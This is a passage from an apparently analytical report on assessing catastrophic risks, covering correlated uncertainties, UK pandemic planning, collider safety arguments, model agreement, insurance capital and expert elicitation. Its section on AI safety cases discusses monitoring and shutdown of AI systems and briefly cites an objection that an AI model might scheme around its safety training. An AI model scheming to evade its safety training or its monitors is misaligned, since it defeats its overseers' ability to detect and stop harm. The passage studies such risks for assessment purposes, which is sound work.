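She treats each factor as lognormal, which means its logarithm follows a bell curve. Multiplying the medians gives 0.0316 × 1,000,000 × 0.00316 = 100 deaths a year.

On a scale of powers of ten, the three intervals extend 0.5, 1 and 0.5 either side of their medians. If the factors are independent, these widths combine as

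√(0.5² + 1² + 0.5²) = √1.5 ≈ 1.22

and 10^1.22 is about 17. The 90% interval for expected deaths therefore runs from 100/17 to 100 × 17, or about 6 to 1,700. The number of people infected contributes 1 of the 1.5 under the square root, which is two thirds of the variance in logarithms. If research showed that this number was exactly a million, the interval would shrink to about 20 to 510. Settling the death rate at its median would only shrink it to about 8 to 1,300, so the assessor should first find out more about how far an outbreak spreads.

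The mean is much higher than the median because a small chance of very high values raises it. For a lognormal quantity, the mean is the median times e^(σ²/2), where σ is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm. Here σ is about 1.71 and the mean is about 435 deaths a year.

All of this assumes that the three factors are independent, meaning that learning one is high gives no reason to raise the others. The assessor may never have written that assumption down, because drawing each factor separately in a simulation builds it in. But a virus that spreads easily may cause outbreaks more often and infect more people in each, and crowded hospitals may then raise the death rate. If the factors are perfectly correlated, their widths add up to 2, and the interval becomes 1 to 10,000.

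| How the factors move | 90% interval | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Deadlier outbreaks infect fewer people (fully opposed), outbreak rate independent | 20 to 510 | 160 |
| All independent | 6 to 1,700 | 435 |
| Partly together (correlation of 0.5 between the logarithms of each pair) | 2 to 4,600 | 1,500 |
| Fully together | 1 to 10,000 | 5,000 |

The median and the assessor's three intervals are the same in every row, with the median at 100, but the mean is more than ten times higher when the factors move together fully than when they are independent. The first row is also possible, since a deadlier disease may lead people to take stronger precautions. If she varied one factor at a time, she would not discover how much her assumption about dependence matters.

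Jackson and colleagues report that most current AI risk models assume their parameters are independent and rarely justify this. They doubt the assumption because an AI model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping it avoid detection. Estimating every correlation takes a lot of work, since five parameters have ten pairs and ten parameters have 45. It also adds new uncertain numbers, which may cancel out the benefit. An easier option is to record the independence assumption in the register and recalculate the result with the parameters rising and falling together.

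*A Critique of Pandemic Catastrophe Modeling* (2019) describes a related way a calculation can hide ignorance. Suppose an analyst knows only that each of two quantities lies between 0 and 1. Their sum could be anything from 0 to 2. If the analyst treats all values of each quantity as equally likely and the two quantities as independent, there is a 75% chance that the sum lies between 0.5 and 1.5. The analyst has no evidence for favouring the middle of the range, yet the sum becomes more concentrated there, relative to its range, as the analyst adds more quantities.

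Sensitivity and pedigree are most useful together. Van der Sluijs and colleagues plot them against each other in a diagnostic diagram to find the inputs that most need attention, which are those that strongly influence the result but have a weak basis. The estimate of infections in the example would be one of these inputs if it came from one old outbreak.

Andrea Saltelli, a statistician, and his colleagues extended the idea to how people use a model. Their *sensitivity auditing*, published in 2013, has seven rules. An auditor checks whether someone is using complicated mathematics to impress, looks for unstated assumptions, and checks whether anyone has exaggerated or played down uncertainty to suit a policy. The modellers should find the sensitive assumptions before their critics do, make their work transparent, and vary the assumptions together instead of one by one. They should also check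 that the model addresses the right question. An auditor of the outbreak example might ask why it counts only deaths, when an outbreak can also cause long illness and an economic crisis.

### The influenza scenario before 2020

British governments named pandemic influenza as the country's most significant civil emergency risk from 2005 until the eve of Covid-19. As in today's register, officials assessed risks through reasonable worst-case scenarios. They grouped similar risks around one scenario and assumed that it represented the others well enough. Human infectious disease had two such scenarios. Hallett gives the figures from the 2019 assessment:

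| | Pandemic influenza | Emerging infectious disease |
|---|---|---|
| Casualties | 32.8 million | 2,000 |
| Deaths | 820,000 | 200 |
| Deaths per 100 casualties | 2.5 | 10 |
| Effect of countermeasures | Not counted | Basic contact tracing controls the outbreak |

The second disease is four times as deadly per case but affects about 16,000 times fewer people. The last row shows that officials had also made opposite assumptions about the response. A reader who missed this would naturally attribute the difference in scale to the diseases themselves. Hallett found that the assessments did not always state which countermeasures a scenario assumed. Nobody assessed a new non-influenza disease that spread too widely for basic contact tracing to control.

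The second scenario came from the 2002–03 outbreak of SARS, a coronavirus. In 2013 a committee of government advisers called an emerging infectious disease "likely", but said it could not yet give any further estimate of likelihood or impact. Later assessments nevertheless gave specific numbers of casualties and deaths. A pedigree score beside those numbers would have shown how little evidence supported them.

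Between 2008 and 2019, the assessments also repeatedly claimed that the health department had a national plan for SARS, which would be the basis for dealing with any future outbreak. The Inquiry asked for the plan but never received it, and Hallett is not satisfied that it existed. The closest documents were two interim plans by individual health agencies. Anyone who had to attach the plan to a register entry would have discovered the problem.

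Hallett concludes that because influenza was the only pandemic-scale scenario, officials gave too little thought to the skills and technology another disease might require. The planners also concentrated on coping with illness and death instead of preventing the spread. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) emphasise in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that the preparations did not account for infection by people without symptoms. In Dewar's terms, "basic contact tracing will contain a new disease" was a load-bearing assumption. Evidence of spread without symptoms would have been a signpost, and a plan for mass testing would have been a hedging action.

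Officials also mostly assessed emergencies one at a time. In July 2019 Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, wrote to the official in charge of the assessment that it did not adequately cover how risks amplify one another. After the pandemic began, a government board noted that lockdown was partly responsible for a 25% fall in GDP between February and April 2020, and that no risk assessment had fully covered such measures. As in the outbreak example, the total harm depended on links between factors that the assessment treated separately.

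Hallett argues that SARS and MERS, both coronavirus diseases, had made a coronavirus pandemic foreseeable. She therefore rejects the claim, made to the Inquiry by some witnesses and departments, that Covid-19 was a "black swan" that nobody could reasonably have foreseen. She wrote with hindsight, but her criticism doesn't depend on anyone having predicted Covid-19. She accepts that experts across the Western world considered influenza the greatest threat and that it was rational to include both scenarios, but she criticises the exclusion of other possibilities.

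Katharine Hammond, who ran the office behind the assessments, argued that no government can plan for everything and that her team lacked the capacity to write multiple pandemic scenarios. Limited capacity is a serious constraint on writing full scenarios, because each needs its own estimates. It is a weaker reason not to record the assumption that separated the two existing scenarios, since that takes only a sentence. No one can show how many lives recording it would have saved.

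### What the UK changed

In 2021 the Royal Academy of Engineering reviewed the method at the government's request and recommended using a range of scenarios for each risk. It also advised officials to rely less on likelihood, which is hard to judge with confidence, and more on impact and preparedness. Hallett agreed with both points.

A later national assessment, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) published, replaced influenza with a new pathogen and an "unassumed transmission route". A pre-2025 version of the Cabinet Office's public register had separate headings for "Key assumptions" and "Variations" in its pandemic entry. Under "Key assumptions", it stated that the scenario did not assume any successful government intervention or change in behaviour. The variations covered other pathogens, some with other routes of transmission. But the main scenario was still an influenza-like illness,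 with up to 840,000 deaths, close to the 2019 figure.

The 2025 register moved to a process that BCI's *Navigating Risks in 2025* (2025) describes as dynamic, in which officials can update a risk as often as the evidence requires. In March 2026 the UK government's *Pandemic Preparedness Strategy* (2026) replaced the influenza strategy of 2011. UKHSA now assesses a coronavirus pandemic as well as an influenza one. Mengesha and colleagues report that the government's 2026 assessment covered all 23 capabilities it would use to respond to emergencies. This addresses another of Hallett's criticisms, that officials had not connected risks to what the country could do.

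These changes make the assumptions easier to see, but they fall short of what Hallett recommended. She wanted governments to stop relying on single reasonable worst-case scenarios, but the 2026 register still uses one for each risk. In her 2024 report, she also found no sign that the latest national assessment dealt with connections between risks.

### Updating an AI risk model when the evidence changes

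A register of assumptions goes out of date unless someone checks it, and for AI that can happen quickly. A September 2026 paper by Jackson and colleagues, which drew on a workshop of 22 experts, proposes a system for tracking the assumptions behind each parameter of an AI risk model. The system would store the evidence for each assumption and the level of confidence in it. The model's maintainers would watch incident databases, intelligence about attackers and records of how customers use AI models for signs that an assumption had failed.

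The participants did not agree on how often to update a risk model, but they generally agreed that changes in the evidence should prompt updates, rather than a fixed schedule alone. Possible triggers include the release of a significantly more capable AI model, a new kind of attack, new evaluation results or the failure of a core assumption. A yearly review could miss a change as fast as the seven-month doubling in OpenAI's research figures. When little has changed, a fixed schedule makes people repeat work for no benefit.

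The proposal is sensible but untested, and a developer that may not want to reopen its assessment could dispute whether a model is "significantly more capable". An assessing body should define the trigger in advance in a form that an outsider could check, such as a score on a named test. It should also keep a latest date for review in case nobody notices that the trigger has been met. Developers hold the records of how people use their models, so an outside body can monitor some assumptions only if developers share that information or the law requires them to. Jackson and colleagues consider it easier to track assumptions than to check a risk model against actual catastrophes, which have not happened.

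### Registers as paperwork

Staff in a large organisation may well fill in an assumption register once and then ignore it. British experience with ordinary risk registers gives some support to this concern. In 2019 the Welsh Government's corporate register did not mention pandemic influenza and covered every civil emergency under the phrase "disruption event". Judging by its scores, the government had become better at dealing with a pandemic. Andrew Goodall, the government's most senior official, admitted to the Inquiry that the entries were too general and probably gave "inappropriate assurance".

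Northern Ireland's health department, by contrast, warned clearly in its 2018–19 risk register that inadequate planning might leave health and social care unable to respond to an emergency. But Hallett found that it took too little action before the pandemic, and the Inquiry heard that the department lacked the resources.

Better entries can help with the Welsh problem. Requiring every entry to name an observable sign that would overturn it would rule out "disruption event". But no format would have given Northern Ireland's department more money or staff. A register can at most show that someone knew of the problem and who decided not to act.

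A list of assumptions can also become too long. In 2017 the board overseeing the next UK risk assessment worried that covering prevention as well as response would reduce "the agility of the document". Dewar and colleagues limit the list to assumptions whose failure would significantly change the plan. Sensitivity analysis can show which assumptions significantly affect the results of a numerical model. In the outbreak example, the independence of the factors and the number of people infected should have careful entries, while the other two factors could share a line.

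The evidence that registers improve decisions is thin. Dewar and colleagues concede that nothing in the short term can prove a planning method works, and they judge theirs by whether planners find it useful. That test is weak because planners may like a method that doesn't improve their plans. An assessing body can apply a stricter test by counting how often an entry has led someone to change an estimate or a decision. If the count is still zero after several years in which the evidence has changed, the register is probably just paperwork. Even a register that people use contains only the assumptions they noticed, so an assessor must allow separately for the chance that the whole model is wrong.

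## Allowing for the chance that the model is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) argue in *Probing the Improbable* that when an expert calculates a one in a billion chance of disaster, that figure is the probability of the disaster assuming the argument behind it is sound. An estimate of the overall probability must also allow for a flaw that nobody has noticed, and so could not have listed in an assumption register.

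### Correcting a small probability

Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. The rules of probability give

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

where P(X|A) means the probability of X given A. A risk report supplies only P(X|A). In the example Ord and colleagues use, that figure is one in a billion. The reader thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it does. Then

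P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶

or about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Almost all of this probability comes from the second term. With the same two guesses, the correction has very different effects on different calculated probabilities:

| Calculated probability | Corrected probability |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | About 1 in 10 |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in a million | About 1 in 500,000 |
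| 1 in a billion | About 1 in a million |
| 1 in a trillion | About 1 in a million |

The product of the two guesses sets a floor, and a more refined calculation cannot take the probability below it. The floor falls only if a flaw becomes less likely or is shown to be probably harmless. The correction can also lower the probability when a catastrophe has been calculated to be almost certain. The correction matters most when the stakes are very high. An extra one in a million chance of a house fire is not worth much thought, but the same chance of a billion deaths is 1,000 expected deaths.

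### Errors of theory, model and calculation

Ord and colleagues divide the possible flaws into three kinds. To predict whether an asteroid will hit the Earth, an astronomer needs a theory of gravity, a model that specifies which bodies to include and where they are, and a calculation. The argument is sound only if the theory and model are accurate enough for the purpose and the calculation is correct:

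P(A) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate | theory adequate) × P(calculation correct)

Lord Kelvin's estimate of the age of the Earth was wrong because his theory was incomplete. He calculated that the planet had taken 20 to 40 million years to cool, but nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats the Earth from inside. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because of a calculation error, in which one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

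The Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1 March 1954 shows how a model can fail even when its makers understand the theory. The designers at Los Alamos predicted an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. They had left out the contribution of lithium-7, a bomb ingredient that turned out to produce most of the energy. Fallout reached parts of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died. The designers were leading experts who knew the stakes were high, so skill and care do not reliably prevent this kind of error.

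Doubt about a theory can also dominate a present-day estimate. Some physicists think that the vacuum of space is only *metastable*, meaning that it could in principle collapse into a lower-energy state and destroy everything in its path. For *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay* (2025), Stone, Saleh and colleagues asked 20 physicists how likely it is that the vacuum is metastable. Seven gave 70–95%, six gave 50%, and seven gave 10% or less. Fourteen of the 20 explained that the standard theory of particle physics predicts a metastable vacuum, but that they doubted the theory holds at such high energies. These physicists accepted the same calculation but differed in how far they trusted the theory behind it. Stone and colleagues stress that the survey has no bearing on the safety of existing or planned physics facilities.

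Error rates in science and medicine give some indication of how often arguments have serious flaws. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 and 10 biomedical papers in every 1,000 would be retracted if all journals received the scrutiny that the leading ones get. Hospital staff get about 1–2% of drug doses wrong. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of statistical results contained errors, mostly in rounding or copying.

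None of these rates comes from risk assessments, and most copying errors would not overturn a paper's conclusion. But a rough figure is enough for the argument. If the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000 when an assessment is seriously flawed, a reader can take "one in a billion" at face value only if far fewer than one in a million assessments are seriously flawed, and nothing in this record suggests that serious flaws are that rare.

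### The safety of particle colliders

Ord and colleagues tested their method on particle colliders, which smash particles together at close to the speed of light. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) opened at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States, some people feared that it could create a "killer strangelet". This hypothetical particle would turn ordinary matter into more strangelets until it had consumed the Earth.

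Two teams of physicists answered with evidence from astronomy. Cosmic rays have caused similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Moon or the stars. One team concluded that the chance of catastrophe over RHIC's ten-year life was below 1 in 50 million. The team that reported to Brookhaven calculated several limits from different assumptions. The weakest was about 1 in 10,000, which the team described in its first draft as leaving "a comfortable margin of error".

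The physicist Adrian Kent objected to these reassurances. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), he points out that a 2 × 10⁻⁸ chance of killing six billion people amounts to 120 expected deaths, and that no government would have approved an experiment certain to kill 120 people. The Brookhaven team later tightened its weakest limit to about 1 in 100,000, which still allows 60,000 expected deaths. Kent argued that the limits alone did not show the experiment to be safe, not that the risk was this large. The figures were upper limits, and all the evidence was consistent with zero risk.

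After Kent's criticism, the Brookhaven team withdrew its reassuring descriptions and relied on theoretical arguments that killer strangelets could not exist. Kent knew of no attempt by the laboratory to seek new authorisation based on the revised case.

The limits also depended on long arguments. Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in the derivation of the 2 × 10⁻⁸ limit. Even if each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than 100,000 times the limit.

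In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) identified a problem with using the Earth's long survival as evidence that planet-destroying disasters are rare. People can only find themselves on a planet that has not been destroyed, so they would observe this survival even if such disasters were common. Tegmark and Bostrom instead used the Earth's relatively late formation, arguing that if disasters were frequent, most civilisations would have arisen earlier than ours. They concluded that accelerators pose a risk of less than 10⁻¹² a year.

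Ord and colleagues describe this as a successful repair to a safety case that RHIC had already relied on for five years. Kent disagreed in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*. He argued that if disasters strike existing planets at a constant rate, a planet's chance of surviving for a given time does not depend on when it formed, so the Earth's formation date is no evidence of how common most such disasters are. He added that part of the calculation relied on natural collisions being at least 1,000 times as dangerous as those in accelerators, when the most cautious assumptions supported a factor of only ten.

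The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, raised a different fear, that it might create a microscopic black hole that would swallow the Earth. The reasons for dismissing this fear changed over time. According to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), advances in string theory undermined an early theoretical argument that accelerators could not make black holes. The legal scholar Eric Johnson writes in *The Black Hole Case* (2009) that CERN's 2003 safety study relied instead on the theory that any such black hole would evaporate.

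Giddings and Mangano (2008) built a case that did not need evaporation. Their *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* has three layers:

1. Several independent derivations suggest that microscopic black holes evaporate almost at once.
2. If they do not evaporate, they probably keep their electric charge. Cosmic rays would then already have made charged black holes that stopped inside the Earth and the Sun, with no visible harm.
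3. If black holes are both stable and neutral, they would either grow too slowly to matter within the Earth's natural lifetime, or have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can see are at least a billion years old.

The second layer is a particularly good backup for the first. A black hole would lose its charge through a quantum process much like the one that makes it evaporate, so anyone who doubts evaporation has reason to doubt that the charge would disappear. In the third layer, Giddings and Mangano assumed the fastest possible growth in the Earth and the slowest possible growth in a star. The two halves of that argument also overlap, so some theories are ruled out by both.

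The case is much stronger than a single small number, but it received little outside scrutiny before CERN relied on it. Johnson reports that the third layer depended on eight white dwarf stars, and that Giddings and Mangano gave the paper to CERN's safety group before showing it to other scientists. Mangano was one of that group's five members. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) concluded that the collisions presented no danger, and a CERN committee later called the group's work "proof". Kent had asked for review by experts with no stake in the experiment.

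Later research has added some reassurance. *Microscopic Black Hole Events in Future Hadron Colliders* (2024) notes that LHC searches have found no sign of microscopic black holes. A safety argument for one collider does not automatically cover a more powerful one, so in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production* (2016), Sokolov and Pshirkov reworked the analysis for a proposed collider with much higher energies.

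### Objections to the correction

Critics can fairly object that the correction replaces a calculation with two guesses, which can mislead. If the chance of a flaw is somewhere between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100, and the chance of catastrophe given a flaw is between 1 in a million and 1 in 100, then correcting a calculated probability of 1 in a billion could give anything up to 1 in 10,000.

Arthur Compton, a leader of the American atomic bomb project, reportedly said that he would have stopped the first test if the chance of destroying the world had been above three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Kent found no such estimate in the Los Alamos analysis. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, suggested that Compton had made up the figure.

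However, someone who takes the calculated figure at face value is also guessing, because they assume the chance of a flaw is zero. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano once described the probability of a black hole disaster as less than 10⁻⁴⁰. People cannot construct arguments reliable enough to justify that confidence. An assessing body should therefore give the calculated figure, the chance of a flaw and the chance of catastrophe given a flaw separately, so that readers can see which part is a guess.

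The chance of catastrophe given a flaw is the hardest of these to estimate. For the LHC, Ord and colleagues suppose for illustration that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths and that the safety argument has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed. The chance of catastrophe given a flaw would then have to be below 0.15%, which they consider too bold to assume without further argument.

Ord and colleagues may have been too cautious. Most possible errors in the safety case would not make a dangerous black hole more likely. For a disaster, the LHC would have to make black holes that do not evaporate, lose their charge, stay inside the Earth and grow quickly. Old stars would also have to have survived the same process. A physicist can give reasons to doubt each of these conditions, and their combined probability could well be far below 0.15%. Ord and colleagues are right that a safety report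 should make that argument explicitly.

A second worry is that the correction can make anything look dangerous. No one can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that with no plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil is just as likely to destroy it, so the two risks cancel out. This answers the pencil case, but people can invent a mechanism for almost any activity and then claim that the stakes are enormous. The best protection is to give contrived scenarios a very low probability before looking at the safety argument. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that this objection has little force for AI, because the probabilities of disaster that people claim for AI are far from tiny.

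The correction also applies to itself, since the argument for it could be wrong, and so could any argument about that. Ord and colleagues suppose that there is a 90% chance that their method is mistaken and the report's figure should stand. The result is

0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶ ≈ 10⁻⁷

which is still about 100 times the original figure. An assessor can stop when further doubt would no longer change the decision.

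Even careful critics make mistakes, and these can go uncorrected for years. In 2015, more than a decade after his paper appeared, Kent corrected a slip that had doubled one of the Brookhaven team's limits, after Johnson queried the figure. The slip did not affect Kent's conclusion.

### Why agreement among models can be weak evidence

A good way to guard against a flawed argument is to support the conclusion with a separate one. If two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, and they fail independently, the chance that both fail is one in a million. But if both rely on a premise that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being false, the chance that both fail is at least 1 in 10,000. Adding more arguments that rely on the same premise cannot reduce the chance that they all fail below that level.

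The same is true of models. Suppose that *n* models are equally accurate and that the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ. Their average is then only as accurate as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent models. If ρ is 0.5, 16 models are worth about 1.9 independent ones, and no number of models is worth more than two.

Models often share parts. *ClimateSet* (2023) notes that the climate model ACCESS-CM2 uses the same atmospheric model as another institute's HadGEM3 models. In influenza forecasting, *A Cluster-Aggregate-Pool (CAP) Ensemble Algorithm for Improved Forecast Performance of influenza-like illness* (2024) reports that the 27 models in a large forecasting project gave very similar predictions. Combining similar models can make the resulting range too narrow. AI models also tend to give similar answers. In *Sixteen models, fewer than two voices* (2026), 16 language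 models responded to 15 cases with no single correct answer, and their answers were on average only as varied as those of fewer than two independent contributors.

Building the models separately isn't enough, because they may still learn from the same data. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) examined a group of neural networks that predicted how a robot would move. The original networks shared some components. Replacing them with separately trained networks roughly halved the group's overconfidence, but ranges that should have contained 68% of outcomes still contained only 15%. An assessing body that cites agreement among models should therefore state which data, components and assumptions the models share.

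### Leaving model-land

Climate scientists have long had to decide how far to trust a group of imperfect models. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) reports that they have not been able to identify a best model from the historical record and have not resolved how to combine the models into a single projection.

The IPCC's 2013 report on the physical science projected that, under its highest-emissions scenario, average temperatures in 2081–2100 would be 2.6 to 4.8°C higher than in 1986–2005. This range covered the middle 90% of the model results, but the report called it only "likely", which in the IPCC's vocabulary means a probability of at least 66%. The report thus allowed up to about a one in three chance that the true figure would lie outside the range, rather than one in ten. The IPCC made this adjustment by judging how much the models might collectively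 be missing, without using a formula, and the adjustment did not show whether the true figure was more likely to fall above or below the range.

Erica Thompson and Leonard Smith's 2019 paper "Escape from model-land" uses the term "model-land" for the imaginary world in which a model's assumptions are all true and its probabilities can be taken literally. They describe two ways out of it. Modellers who get frequent feedback, as weather forecasters do, can use it to learn how far to trust their predictions. Most catastrophes don't provide that feedback, so experts have to judge how well the model represents the world, as the IPCC did. That judgement may be wrong, but an assessor who leaves it out is assuming that the model is perfect.

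Parker and Risbey argue in *False Precision, Surprise and Improved Uncertainty Assessment* that reports of uncertainty should be *faithful*, conveying what the assessor believes about the uncertainty, and *complete*, covering every significant source of it. A scientist who publishes a precise probability but believes that the evidence supports only a wide range is being falsely precise. Parker and Risbey criticise a set of British climate projections from 2009 for giving probabilities that they think climate science could not justify, such as those for rainfall on London's wettest summer day in the 2080s.

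Reporting a range instead of a single number can change decisions. Suppose a minister will adopt a policy only if the probability of some outcome is above 65%. She may go ahead if the experts report 70%, but hesitate if they report 60–80%, even though the midpoint of that range is also 70%.

Parker and Risbey also warn against ignoring surprises. One method for combining climate models gives zero probability to any amount of warming that none of the models predicts.

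### Insurers and the "1 in 200" year

Insurers have to turn uncertain models into sums of money. The European Union's Solvency II rules require an insurer to hold enough capital to have a 99.5% chance of surviving the next year. The industry calls this a "1 in 200" standard, and some actuaries worry that the phrase gives false confidence in insurers' strength.

Bradley (2024) explains the usual method in *Catastrophe insurance decision making when the science is uncertain*. The insurer uses a model to estimate the probability of each possible size of loss, and then holds the smallest amount of capital, *Z*, for which

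P(loss > Z) ≤ 0.5%

All of this depends on the model. The standard database of hurricanes that hit the Atlantic coast of the United States contains only about 300 storms, about a third of them major. Modellers disagree about which causes to include, and one leading firm uses 13 models to predict how often hurricanes will reach land. Climate change may also make the past a poor guide.

A modest doubt about the model is enough to break the 1 in 200 standard. Suppose that there is a 10% chance that the insurer's model is badly wrong, and that if so the company has a 5% chance of failing each year. Its overall chance of failure is

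0.9 × 0.005 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.0095

or about 1 in 105. The formula thus matters well beyond one in a billion risks.

An insurer could respond by holding enough capital to meet the standard under every credible model. If the required capital is £2 billion, £3 billion and £5 billion under three such models, it would hold £5 billion instead of the average of £3.3 billion. But capital is expensive, and an insurer that holds more must charge more, which may make insurance unaffordable for the people who most need it. The amount of capital also depends on which models count as credible.

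Bradley finds evidence that insurers charge extra when the science is unclear, but little evidence that they explicitly model this doubt beyond averaging different models. A regulator cannot tell from the "1 in 200" figure how much insurers have allowed for it.

### Confidence in AI safety cases

A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. Nuclear and aviation engineers use them, and some AI developers and regulators now want to use them for AI. Because a safety case has many parts, small doubts add up. If it has ten independent steps, all of them necessary, and the developer is 95% sure of each, the probability that the whole argument holds is

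0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60%

If the steps are not independent, the chance that the argument holds could range from 50%, if no two steps ever fail together, to 95%, if they all fail together. If that chance is 60%, the developer has failed to show that the system is safe. The chance of disaster is not necessarily 40%, however, because the system may be safe even if the argument is flawed.

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried to put numbers on part of a safety case template, which argues that an AI system does not pose an unacceptable risk of cyberattacks. They focused on a claim that the developer could detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take the system offline within seven days. For this claim to hold, monitors must detect every such attack within a day, staff must revise the safety case within five days, and the company must then shut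 the system down within one more day.

For illustration, the researchers gave these three claims probabilities of 60%, 90% and 80%. Multiplying these by the probabilities of the supporting assumptions gave only about 20% for the seven-day claim. A more cautious method, which adds up the doubts instead, gave zero. To be 95% sure of the claim, a developer would need to be about 99.3% sure of each of its seven components. The researchers expect that to be very hard, and this argument was only a fragment of the full case.

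The researchers also needed a source for the probabilities. Many of the claims concern future behaviour, such as whether executives would shut down a profitable system. The researchers used a panel of 50 copies of one language model (GPT-4o-mini), assigned roles such as economist or policy analyst, to estimate the probability that each of eight objections to the safety case was correct. The panel's estimates were between 62% and 73% for seven of them, including the objection that developers have incentives not to shut a system down, but only 19% for the objection that an AI model might scheme to get around its safety training.

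When the researchers ran the panel ten times, its answers varied little, which they count as an advantage. But consistent answers from 50 copies of the same model are weak evidence that the answers are right, since the copies share their training and probably their blind spots. The researchers also tested the method on 100 general forecasting questions, where the panel was better calibrated than the human forecasters on Metaculus, a forecasting website. That gives some reason to trust it on similar questions, but less reason to trust it on how a particular company would behave in an emergency.

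Other difficulties would remain even with better experts. Monitoring, revision and shutdown may depend on the same staff and budget, so the three could fail together. Multiplication also penalises thoroughness, because every extra step lowers the result, even if the developer added it to make the reasoning clearer. And no one can easily estimate the harm from a kind of attack nobody has yet imagined.

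Barrett and colleagues conclude that it is hard to put a credible number on a whole safety case, but that trying to do so can improve the case. They suggest adding separate lines of evidence for the same claim, as Giddings and Mangano did, and asking people outside the company to look for flaws. Kent had similarly called, in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, for one group to argue that a collider experiment is safe and another to play devil's advocate.

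Rough probabilities can also show a developer what to improve first. In the seven-day example, raising confidence in the monitoring from 60% to 90% would increase the total by half, while raising confidence in the revision process from 90% to 99% would increase it by only a tenth.

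## Gathering expert judgement and reporting disagreement

Catastrophic risk assessments need many probabilities that no dataset contains, such as the chance that a safety argument has a hidden flaw, so someone has to judge them. *Expert elicitation* is a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities or quantities from experts. A committee can also produce such figures, but its members tend to follow whoever speaks first or has the highest rank, and its report usually gives a single agreed answer.

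### How an elicitation works

Suppose a government wants to know how much AI will help criminals who attack small companies with ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. It needs people who understand both cybercrime and AI, and there are few of them. For *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), a study of this question, Murray, Quarks and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. In a panel this small, the choice of experts can matter as much as the method. The organisers should look for experts who disagree, and record who declined and who has a financial interest in the answer.

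Many specialists have never had to express their knowledge as probabilities, so they need some training. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) describes giving experts forecasting advice and simple exercises that show whether they are overconfident.

Questions put to experts need definite answers. Two experts can't be sure they disagree about a question as vague as "Will AI help ransomware gangs?" In one study, researchers instead named a task from a standard hacking test and asked experts to imagine an AI model that could reliably solve that task but none harder. The experts then estimated, for example, the probability that a criminal group with full access to that model would complete a particular step of an attack.

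Each expert answers privately at first, so that nobody anchors on a colleague's figure. The study followed the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate), which asks for a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess and the expert's confidence that the truth lies between the two limits. Letting experts choose their own confidence level is meant to reduce overconfidence, but it makes their ranges hard to compare. A 2018 guide to the protocol by Hemming and colleagues therefore stretches or shrinks each range to a common level. If an expert's best guess is 20%, with a range of 10% to 40% and 60% confidence, the analyst multiplies the distance from the best guess to each limit by 90/60 to get a 90% interval:

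20 − 1.5 × 10 = 5% and 20 + 1.5 × 20 = 50%

This is only a rule of thumb, and with other figures it can produce a limit below 0% or above 100%, which the analyst has to cut off.

The experts then see one another's estimates and discuss the reasons for them. In the ransomware study, they met online, and *superforecasters* (people with a record of accurate short-term forecasts) ran the discussion. The aim is to share evidence and find out whether the experts have read the question differently. They don't have to agree. Each expert then gives a second private estimate, and the analyst combines the second estimates.

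These steps don't prevent every mistake. One of the nine experts gave a figure three times lower than the no-AI baseline, apparently without noticing the baseline. Another gave the same estimate no matter how difficult a task the AI model could solve. An analyst who saw only the group average would miss both mistakes.

Three well-known methods arrange the steps differently:

| | Delphi | IDEA | Cooke's classical model |
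|---|---|---|---|
| Contact between experts | Anonymous, usually in writing | Open discussion between two private estimates | Often a discussion of the subject, then private estimates |
| Test of each expert | None | Optional | Essential, on questions with known answers |
| Usual way to combine | Average or median, all experts equal | Average, all experts equal | Average, weighted by test results |

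Delphi's anonymity protects junior experts from senior ones, but makes it harder to question someone's reasoning. Saeri and colleagues, who used Delphi to survey 272 experts on AI risks, say that repeated rounds can remove artificial disagreement, such as disagreement caused by misunderstanding a definition. Estimates may also converge because people dislike standing out, so convergence alone does not show that a panel has become more accurate.

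### Scoring experts on questions with known answers

Delphi and IDEA normally give every expert the same weight. Roger Cooke developed the *classical model* to give more weight to experts who have shown that they can judge their own uncertainty. Experts answer the questions of interest and a set of calibration questions from their own field. The analyst knows the answers to the calibration questions, or soon will, but the experts do not.

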